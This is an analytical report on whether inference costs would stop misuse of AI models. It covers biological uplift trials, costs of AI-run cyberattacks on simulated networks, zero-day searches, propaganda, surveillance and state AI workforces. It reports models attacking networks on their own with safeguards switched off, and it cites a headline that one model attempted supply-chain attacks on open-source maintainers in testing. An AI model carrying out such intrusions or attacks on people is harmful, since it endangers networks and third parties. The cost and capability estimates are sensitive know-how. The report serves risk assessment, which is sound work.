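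Some AI developers have run their own trials, but the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and found one only at Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and some with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

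Anthropic's later trials used people with more training. The April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours of working time to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

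The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. The best plan had two critical errors. The groups were small, and an earlier group using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, so differences of about one error may not mean much.

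In a second trial, ten biologists spent up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview planning a catastrophic biological attack. The graders judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. This was the card's only test to cover chemical weapons, for which there is much less evidence than for biological ones.

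The model's help to the biologists would cost roughly $15 at most at K3's price. Someone who sent a message every minute for 16 hours and got 1,000 tokens back each time would receive just under a million tokens. The model also did about as well with nobody guiding it, averaging 4.0 critical errors over five runs in which it used software tools by itself.

For a harmless biological design task in the same card, Anthropic did limit each attempt to one million tokens. The model had to work out how some RNA sequences functioned from a small set of measurements, then design better ones. Its average result was in the top quarter when compared with the results of 57 people who had taken the same test. Anthropic ran the task eight times. If every attempt used the full million tokens, and all were charged at K3's price for output, the eight attempts would cost $120.

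Ordinary data analysis costs even less. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested AI systems on its own benchmark for analysing experimental results. The best combination of model and software passed 50.3% of the time, at an average of $1.34 a run, so a hundred runs would cost $134. A project that relied on such a system would have to check its work.

The amount of output does not look like the main limit in any of these studies. Model capability seems to matter more, judging by the mistakes that models have stopped making since 2025 and, less certainly, by the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. By June 2026, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people to do harm. If someone stole such a model's weights, their advantage would come mostly from having the model at all, since a few million tokens would be comparatively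 easy to pay for.

### If skill and materials are the real obstacle

Some people doubt that weapons projects are held back by a lack of advice from a model. A project also needs a laboratory, materials and people who can do the work. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and simplified some of the tasks, but only about 6% of the participants finished. Anthropic likewise warns that a significant gap would remain between even a perfect written plan and carrying it out.

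If this is right, the price of inference hardly matters. Someone who can't do the laboratory work will fail whether they spend $84 or $84,000 on a model's advice. The difficulty of that work may be a good reason to worry less about stolen models, but it would protect people just as well if the models were free to run, so it isn't evidence that running costs protect anyone.

The tacit knowledge barrier may also be weaker than it looks. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) separate basic laboratory skills from expert judgement. They think people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks and a whole written procedure in weeks or months, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. In their view, lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard, since universities in the United States alone awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in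 2022.

The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without a model taught themselves to grow cells within eight weeks, which the researchers had expected to be hard, but very few managed the whole sequence. The harder skill is judging what has gone wrong. A good model might supply that judgement in a conversation, which doesn't take many tokens. Mythos Preview was still poor at this in April. The experts who tested it complained that it sounded equally confident about guesses and established facts, and that it rarely challenged a bad idea.

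### Known facts and original research

The $84 estimate assumes that somebody already knows the answers. If a project needed a new discovery, the model might have to explore thousands of ideas before it found one that worked. That could take so much output that the cost would matter again.

Models are better at following established methods than at devising new ones. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared them with PhD biologists on practical tasks done at a computer. The best models matched or beat the biologists where the procedure was well documented, but had mixed results where the task called for creativity. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic similarly judged that the model could help with known weapons but could not replace the rare experts that a new kind of weapon would require.

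That may soon change. Anthropic had already said its judgement on new weapons was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. OpenAI has begun to test directly for original research ability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test of whether the model can predict the results of unpublished experiments and another of whether it can invent new methods in computational biology.

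Nobody knows how much output a new discovery of this kind would take, but the range of possible costs is easy to work out. A copy of K3 that wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping would produce about 1.6 billion tokens in a year:

| Amount of use | Output tokens | Cost at K3's hosted price |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest user in the Active Site trial | 1.4 million | $21 |
| 100 messages a day for eight weeks | 5.6 million | $84 |
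| One copy writing for a year | 1.6 billion | $24,000 |
| 100 copies writing for a year | 160 billion | $2.4 million |

Most individuals could not afford the amount in the last row, though a government easily could. Even at that scale, testing may limit the project more than the cost of inference, because a small laboratory can run only so many experiments in a year. Once there are more ideas than the laboratory can test, further ideas are of little use unless a computer can sort the good ones from the bad.

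Computers can do some of that sorting, but this also takes computation. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which the company's models designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, a normal part of drug development. In one setup, a model had 48 hours and up to 12,500 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s to run specialised design programs. Using the full allowance would take about 260 chips running at once. At an assumed $2 to $3 per chip-hour, it would cost $25,000 to $37,500, several hundred times as much as the eight weeks of advice. Original design work can therefore be expensive even when the language model's own output costs little.

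### Small models for biology

The cost argument mostly leaves out biological AI tools, the group that includes the design programs in that project. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes these tools as models that do things like predict the structure of proteins or design new molecules. Many of them are free to download. Most of the worry about stolen weights concerns huge general models that each need a dedicated server, but someone who wants a biological tool may not have to steal it and may pay much less to run it.

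Specialized biology models are also cheap to train. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices. With 2026 hardware it could cost as little as $50,000, which is less than the rent for one K3 server over the eight weeks. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as the later AlphaFold 3. When training costs this little, the cost of running the finished model is unlikely to stop anyone, although searching through very many designs can still be expensive, as it was in Anthropic's project.

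Some developers withhold their tools or publish only some of the details, and AI might help people get around those limits. *ReproBAIT* (October 2026), the paper behind AISI's article, tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited information. The agents worked without internet access, on graphics chips like those available to rent. They reproduced some of the tools' functions well, but none clearly rebuilt the most complex tools.

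The problem extends to chemical weapons. Seger and colleagues noted in 2023 that people could repurpose ordinary AI tools from the pharmaceutical industry to help design them, and that a model doesn't have to be large or general to be dangerous.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computation. Righetti and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2 learned from a public collection of protein structures that took scientists decades and about $12 billion to assemble. A tool for a harmful purpose might need measurements that nobody has yet made or published. The researchers aren't sure how often this will happen, and some narrow but dangerous tools may need little data. When a tool does need new measurements, restricting access to the most dangerous new datasets would do more good than relying on the price of computing.

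## How much does an AI-run cyberattack cost?

In the biology example, eight weeks of advice used 5.6 million output tokens. An AI agent that attacks a computer network can use 100 million tokens in one attempt, because it works alone for hours, running software, reading the results and choosing its next step. Cyberattacks therefore fall between projects that need a few answers and schemes that need a model to run constantly. Most of the figures for what these attempts cost come from AISI, which has models attack simulated company networks known as cyber ranges.

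### The price of one attempt

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with private models released some months earlier. One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular security skill. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5.

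The longer test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the attacker starts with some access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

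| Model | One run of 100 million tokens | One short task, reliably solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The figures for short tasks compare Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro. Each comparison covers only the tasks that both models solved every time, so the hardest ones are missing.

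All these costs are based on the model developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers and warns that real costs may vary. A developer can also sell below cost to attract customers. The $1.19 is the price for a DeepSeek customer, and someone hosting the model privately might pay far more.

Even $85 is only 85 cents per million tokens, probably because most of the tokens are input that the servers had already stored, which costs far less than output.

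At an assumed $100 an hour, a human expert would earn $2,000 for the 20 hours, which is 24 times the price of an Opus run and about 1,700 times the price of a V4-Pro run. However, the price of a run is not the price of a successful attack, because these models did not finish the attack, whereas the expert would. In an earlier AISI test that included Opus 4.6, the best run of any model reached 22 of the 32 steps. Someone with $85 could have bought one Opus run or 71 V4-Pro runs, but the 71 runs would be of little use if they all stopped at the same obstacle.

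### One success in ten

Kimi K3 did better than either of the open-weight models in that study. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it jointly, and CAISI (2026) published the results on July 23. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

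Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has proposed a useful measure for results like this one:

> cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

At K3's prices, a rough estimate for a run that uses 100 million tokens, one million of them output, is about $45 if the servers had stored nearly all the input and about $312 if they had stored none. With one success in ten runs, a completed attack would cost between $450 and $3,120, which is close to the expert's $2,000 and may be more. But one success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the real cost per success could be several times lower or many times higher.

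If the true success rate is one in ten, an attacker with money can make up for K3's unreliability by running it repeatedly. Twenty runs would cost $900 to $6,240 and give an 88% chance of at least one success. In a real company, though, the failed attempts might alert the security staff. The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a way through. CAISI concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

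Money would have helped K3 much less on the other test, ExploitBench. This public test from Carnegie Mellon University gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack, or exploit. Its 41 tasks are all based on flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

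The scores are less lopsided because the test also counts partial progress. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2%. The article also suggests that K3's weakness may come from its training data. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models, and because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, those outputs would have contained few examples of that skill. This is speculation built on an accusation, but if it is right, users could not expect to fix the weakness by letting the model write for longer.

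AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results are closer to what someone who stole the weights would get than to what a paying customer gets.

### What more tokens buy

Spending more on an attempt does help, up to a point. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

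> success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, b, to the success rate, but costs twice as much as the doubling before it. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

As an illustration, AISI describes a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, to 2.4 billion tokens. The most expensive run at the 50-million limit cost just under $60, so at that rate the larger budget would cost less than $3,000. The cost rises exponentially with the success rate, but it starts low enough that several more doublings are affordable.

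However, the trend has to continue, and often it doesn't. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks falls as the budget grows, then rises again. Past the low point, much of the extra money goes on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

On The Last Ones, some models keep improving as they use more tokens, while others stall. When AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens took them up to 59% further, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular skill to get this improvement. But in the chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early, while the newest climb steeply after the first million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step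 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in the July study and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack the hacking skill for the next step or because they lose track of a long job.

Using a newer model increased the number of steps completed far more than using more tokens did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8, nearly six times as many. With ten times as many tokens, a model completed at most 1.6 times as many steps.

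We can estimate what it would have cost to make up for a weaker model by buying more tokens. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, it would reach about 15.6 steps with 100 million tokens, 5.8 more than with a tenth of that budget. If each further tenfold increase added the same number of steps, completing the other 16.4 would take about 68 billion tokens, or $57,000 at the price of the Opus runs. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes that every step is equally hard. Nobody had to spend that much, because Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in April, two months after Opus 4.6 came out, and AISI's usual limit is 100 million tokens.

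Longer jobs also need disproportionately more tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* covers another AISI study, in which a job that takes an expert an hour cost models millions of tokens and a week-long job cost billions. In the same study, raising one model's budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, extended the jobs it could manage from about 40 minutes of expert work to about four hours. That is six times as long for 20 times the tokens, which gives:

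> tokens ≈ constant × (expert hours)^1.7

When a job doubles in length, the expert's pay doubles but the model's token bill roughly triples. At the price of the Opus runs, a billion tokens would cost $850. If a model needed five billion for a week's work, the bill would be $4,250, slightly more than the $4,000 an expert would earn for 40 hours at $100 an hour. The model may still appeal to a criminal who can't find an expert willing to do the work.

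### A harder network

By the autumn, The Last Ones had become too easy for the best private models. AISI's next major test was Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the costs. The last column below shows the rent for an eight-chip server over the same number of hours, at about $66 an hour.

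| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time | Server rent for that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours | about $1,020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours | about $2,830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The $50 figure got much of the attention, but it is less than a third of the median cost.

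The rent is only a rough guide to what a thief with stolen weights might pay, since the thief's server might be slower than OpenAI's, or one server might not be enough. Still, an attack that costs a customer $168 would probably cost a lone thief about $1,000, which is less than the assumed pay for 20 hours of expert work.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a chart in which GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, nearly completes The Last Ones. The model did far worse against Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caveat that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped, so a larger budget might have been enough. But better training allowed its two successors to succeed every time, and allowed the newer one to do so at 61% lower cost than the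 older.

In AISI's test, Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have escaped notice in a real company. An error in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

The most capable open-weight model has also improved since the summer. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it level with Anthropic's June model on three new ranges that have better security than The Last Ones, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi's parity with Anthropic's model is surprising because Moonshot had tried to make Kimi worse at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1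 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before it released the weights.

Capability has limited AI-run attacks on a single network much more than money has. Models that could carry out such an attack did so for tens or hundreds of dollars at hosted prices, and estimates for private servers are only in the low thousands. Failed attempts mostly stalled at budgets that almost any criminal could have afforded several times over.

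### Searching for unknown flaws

Cost matters more when someone doesn't know in advance whether there is anything to find. Attackers and defenders both look for zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. A search may take hundreds or thousands of runs, most of which may find nothing.

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on real software and hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Kimi K3 had no confirmed success on it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made real progress in its research but did not turn it into a working result. The model did much better in simulated attacks, where it kept track of long tasks and recovered from setbacks that had stopped GLM-5.2. Its difficulty with real software therefore seems to come more from limited skill than from too few tokens.

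The best private models have gone further. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. Its successful runs also cost substantially less than Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both models. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, where the leading models had averaged 76% in July.

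The price of a successful run is a poor guide to the price of a search, because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. In Irregular's earlier work with AISI, which used its own simulated challenges, the average run cost up to $20 on most hard challenges and almost $100 on a few. If finding a new flaw took runs of similar size, the cost would depend mainly on how often they worked:

| Share of runs that find a serious flaw | Cost per flaw at $20 a run | Cost per flaw at $100 a run |
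|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |

The success rates here are assumptions, and real ones will vary widely across software. They fall as software gets more secure and rise as models improve. At one success in 10,000 runs, the search is too expensive for most individuals, but a better model that succeeds once in 100 runs lets them afford it again.

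### Thousands of targets

An attacker who targets many networks has to pay for each one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking 10,000 networks as hard as Zero Energy would cost $1.7 million at hosted prices. A thief running a similar model privately would need the hardware to do it. At 15.4 hours each, the attacks would take 154,000 hours of server time. Finishing them within a month would require about 210 eight-chip servers, or nearly 1,700 chips, which would cost about $10 million to rent.

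Running several attacks on each server would reduce the rent. If it cut the cost per token to a ninth, as simultaneous requests did in the H200 test of K3, the rent would fall from $10 million to around $1.1 million. The real saving would probably be smaller, because a long-running agent needs much more of a server's working memory than a short request does. The attacker could also stop runs early if they were going badly, and many companies are easier to break into than Zero Energy. Still, a million dollars or more is a serious expense, and so many servers would be hard to find during a chip shortage or to rent without attracting attention.

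A zero-day in widely used software can lower the cost per target, because the attacker pays for the search once and can use the flaw against everyone who runs that software until its maker fixes it. Spread over 10,000 targets, a $100,000 search costs $10 per target, plus the cost of any further work each one needs.

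## Which harmful uses need a model to run at large scale, and who could pay?

Attacking 10,000 networks can cost a million dollars or more because each network needs its own long run of the model. Costs would also grow with scale for a propagandist who wants a model to talk to millions of voters, a secret police force that wants it to read everyone's messages, or a government that wants thousands of copies working day and night as engineers. If high running costs prevent any misuse, they should prevent uses like these.

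It is easy to overestimate how much output a large campaign needs, though. Some that reached a great many people used very little text.

### Campaigns a small model could run

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, who works at RAND, estimated how much computation an AI would need to repeat past harmful campaigns. He split each campaign into small tasks, such as writing one post or making one image. He measured how much computation such tasks take on a V100, an NVIDIA chip from 2017, using small open models such as Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. He then simulated each campaign many times, randomly choosing the number of messages, their length and the size of the model from plausible ranges. To allow for work he hadn't measured, such as looking up a victim online, he multiplied the highest estimates by ten.

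The table gives the ranges for four of the campaigns. The last column shows what generating the text with Kimi K3 would cost, at Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens.

| Campaign | Simulated work | Time allowed | Text at K3's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens | 15 to 30 days | $38 to $150 |
| E-mail fraud against the company Ubiquiti | 2,500 to 25,000 messages of 100 to 500 tokens, and two images | 15 to 30 days | $4 to $188 |
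| Fake nude images for blackmail | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days | none |
| Telephone fraud with a cloned voice | one spoken reply of 10 to 30 tokens | 1 to 2 seconds | under a tenth of a cent |

Puri found that a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could do most of this work. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed even his highest estimates of the computing power needed for every campaign. The text for the Brexit bots is at most 10 million tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations to write that much, which an eight-chip B300 server at full speed performs in two seconds.

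All of this assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, and Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved it. He cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on politics than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. For the two text campaigns, the assumption hardly affects the conclusion, because anyone who found the small models inadequate could use K3 for less than $200, or less than $2,000 if the work took ten times as many tokens.

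Past campaigns are a less convincing guide to size. They took place before language models could write the messages, so the number of messages partly reflects how much people and simple programs could produce. The Brexit campaign used 13,000 accounts to post about 65,000 tweets in two weeks, or about five per account. Puri writes that the campaign is thought to have influenced the vote, but doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. A campaign designed around AI might try to argue with each voter individually, which takes far more text.

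### Talking to ten million people

Suppose that a campaign wants K3 to have a conversation with each of ten million people. Each conversation has ten exchanges, in which the person writes 50 tokens and the model answers with 200. The model also starts with 500 tokens of instructions, and it rereads everything before each reply. Over the whole conversation it reads about 16,750 tokens and writes 2,000:

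> output: 2,000 tokens × $15 per million = 3 cents
>
> input: 16,750 tokens × $3 per million = 5 cents
>
> ten million people × 8 cents = $800,000

If the servers store the earlier part of each conversation, the total falls to about $430,000. Written reasoning four times as long as K3's answers would add 12 cents per person, for a total of $1.6 million to $2 million.

Someone running K3 privately would have to find 6 to 32 eight-chip servers to finish the conversations in a month, depending on how much the model reasons. This estimate assumes that each server generates 1,200 tokens a second, the rate at which a private operator's cost roughly matches Moonshot's price.

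A smaller model would be much cheaper. One with 7 billion parameters needs about a fifteenth of K3's computation per token, so if prices follow computation, running it without reasoning would cost roughly $30,000 to $55,000. However, the persuasion experiment that Puri cites tested single messages. A better model may have a bigger advantage in a long argument, where it has to respond to what the other person says.

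Persuasion on this scale was affordable even with the models of 2022. The largest open models then were about the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. One of them, BLOOM, could write about 200 million tokens a day on an eight-chip NVIDIA A100 server that rented for about $10 an hour. Matching 1% of the posts on Twitter meant writing about 6.7 million posts a day. At 55 tokens each, that would have taken nearly two servers and cost about $160,000 a year, roughly a hundredth of the estimated cost of training a model like GPT-3. The same amount of text from K3 would cost about $2 million a year at the hosted price, but K3 is far more capable.

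A propagandist would probably find it easier to generate the text than to reach an audience. Ten million conversations require a very large number of accounts or phone numbers that the platforms don't block, and ten million people willing to reply. Most individuals couldn't afford the inference for this kind of campaign if they insisted on a model like K3, but a political party, a rich criminal group or any government could.

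### Reading everyone's messages

Puri concedes that more computation means more harm in mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones. He doesn't estimate the cost of surveillance, but he describes a similar, harmless job in which a company with 1,000 employees screens its e-mail for fraud. Each person receives 100 e-mails of 100 tokens each, which makes 10,000 tokens per person and 10 million for the company. Puri gives the company's total as 800,000, which is an arithmetic slip.

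If a government read that much from each of ten million people every day, the model would take in 100 billion tokens daily. Assume that it also writes 1,000 tokens about each person, including its reasoning. At K3's hosted prices:

> reading: 100 billion tokens × $3 per million = $300,000 a day
>
> writing: 10 billion tokens × $15 per million = $150,000 a day
>
> total: $450,000 a day, or about $164 million a year

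A government would probably want its own servers, if only so that no foreign company could see the messages. Reading is more efficient than writing because the chips can process many tokens of a message at once but must write an answer one token at a time. At a tenth of its peak speed, an eight-chip server could read about 3 billion tokens a day, so 33 servers could handle the reading. Writing the answers would take another 96 servers, each producing 1,200 tokens a second. Together, the roughly 130 servers would cost $54 million at Exxact's price and draw a little under 2 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is small for a data centre.

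The government could cut this cost by having a small model read everything first. The model in Puri's e-mail example has about 500 million parameters and needs roughly a two-hundredth of K3's computation per token. If it picked out 1% of people each day and K3 read only their messages, the total cost would be about $2.2 million a year at hosted prices. On private hardware, K3's share of the work would need one or two servers.

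That arrangement would miss anyone who got past the small model, perhaps by using hints or private slang. This might not matter to a government that only wanted to find critics who speak openly. The expense therefore mainly hinders reading everyone's messages carefully all the time. A government also needs access to the text of the messages, which encryption may prevent no matter how many chips it owns.

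### A workforce that never stops

A standing workforce of AI engineers or weapons researchers is more expensive, because each copy works all the time and a small model can't do the difficult parts. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of K3 writes $24,000 worth of output in a year. But an agent also rereads the record of its work. If it reads 99 stored tokens for every one it writes, as in the lowest cost estimate for a long cyberattack, the annual cost roughly triples to $70,000.

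| Copies working for a year | Cost at K3's hosted prices | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $7 million | about 4 |
| 1,000 | $70 million | about 42 |
| 100,000 | $7 billion | about 4,200 |

The server counts again assume 1,200 tokens a second per server, and are probably too low because each agent's record also takes up memory. But the rent may be lower than the hosted price. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) includes a late-November index price of $7.19 an hour for one B300, or about $58 for a server of eight. At that rate, 42 servers would cost about $21 million a year.

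These prices are for K3's output, and K3 may not be good enough to do the job. Ord's argument about inference scaling matters most here. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation to work at the level of a skilled engineer, the cost of running 1,000 copies would rise from $70 million a year to $7 billion, which few organisations could afford.

A weapons project might not need this many copies, because 100 might already produce more ideas than its laboratory could test. Software projects have fewer such limits, and a government that wanted to develop its own more advanced AI could probably use as many copies as it could run.

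### What terrorists have spent

Most terrorist attacks cost very little. The official account of the London bombings of July 2005 put the bombers' spending at under £8,000, which would pay for roughly ten days on one K3 server. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks put their cost at between $400,000 and $500,000, about the price of one such server. Groups with budgets like these could pay for advice from a model, and the September 11 group could have rented a private server for months, but neither group could have paid for an AI workforce.

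The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had far more money. Its sarin plant is commonly estimated to have cost about $30 million, and US Senate investigators estimated its assets at around a billion dollars. For $30 million, the cult could have bought more than 70 of the servers that run K3, or paid to run 100 copies continuously for four years. Running a thousand copies for one year would have cost more than twice as much as the plant.

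Aum's failures also fit the evidence that weapons projects need skill more than volume. The cult tried to make biological weapons as well, and in 1993 it released anthrax in Tokyo but made no one seriously ill, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. It had plenty of money but lacked good judgement about biology, which a capable model might have supplied in a few conversations at a price even a poor group could afford.

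Few terrorist groups have been as rich as Aum, and even a group that rich would have to rent or buy the equipment without attracting attention. Lack of money keeps poorer groups from the uses that need the most computation, but terrorists have rarely needed those.

### What criminals earn

Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's computers and demand payment to release them, could afford much more than most terrorists. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit counted $734 million in ransomware payments reported by financial companies for 2024, down from $1.1 billion for 2023. The typical payment in 2024 was about $155,000, enough to rent a K3 server for more than three months. These figures leave out unreported payments, so the true total is higher.

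The largest gangs take a sizeable part of this money. In 2024, US prosecutors said that LockBit had received at least $500 million from its victims over several years. Attacking 10,000 networks with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would cost a paying customer $1.7 million, or cost someone who had stolen the model up to $10 million in server rent. LockBit could have afforded either amount, even after sharing its income with the people who carried out its attacks.

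Fraud brings in even more. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost in 2023 to schemes in which criminals use business e-mail to trick employees into sending money. One company, Ubiquiti, lost more than $46 million in 2015. The text of the e-mails would cost at most $188 and the second-hand chips a few thousand dollars, which is negligible compared with these losses.

A criminal also doesn't need all the money at the start. They can run a model against a few targets, collect from one of them and spend the proceeds on more computation. If the attacks are profitable, cost limits how quickly a gang can expand more than how large it can eventually become. Cost is a better barrier to crimes that bring in no money, such as surveillance or sabotage, because the attacker has to fund the whole plan from savings.

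### Small states and missing data centres

Almost any government could afford the $54 million for 130 servers, but the hardware may be harder to find than the money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of cloud regions, the places where public cloud companies rent out computing. In 2024, only 39 countries had a cloud region, and only 30 of those had AI chips to rent. China and the United States had 49 of the regions with AI chips, and all other countries together had 52.

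Even some rich countries own few of the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the UK, Germany and Japan as playing "marginal roles" in AI supercomputers, although all three were once leaders in ordinary supercomputing. This matters much more to a government that wants 100,000 AI engineers than to one that wants a few copies of K3, which can run on a single server.

A country can also use data centres abroad. The same paper notes that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, since people can rent many of them from other countries. The count of cloud regions also leaves out machines that a government owns privately. A country with no public AI chips could buy 130 servers and put them in a building with a modest power supply, if a seller would deliver them.

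Sanctions can make that last condition important. North Korea has little legal access to advanced chips, but it has enough money for a project of this size. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which is nearly 28 times the price of those 130 servers. For a government like this, the obstacle is getting the equipment or secretly using someone else's.

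### China has the money but not the chips

A large rival such as China is the clearest example of a country where chips are scarcer than money. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Ownership is even more uneven. Epoch AI estimates that, leaving out smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned 71%.

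Chinese chips have not closed the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

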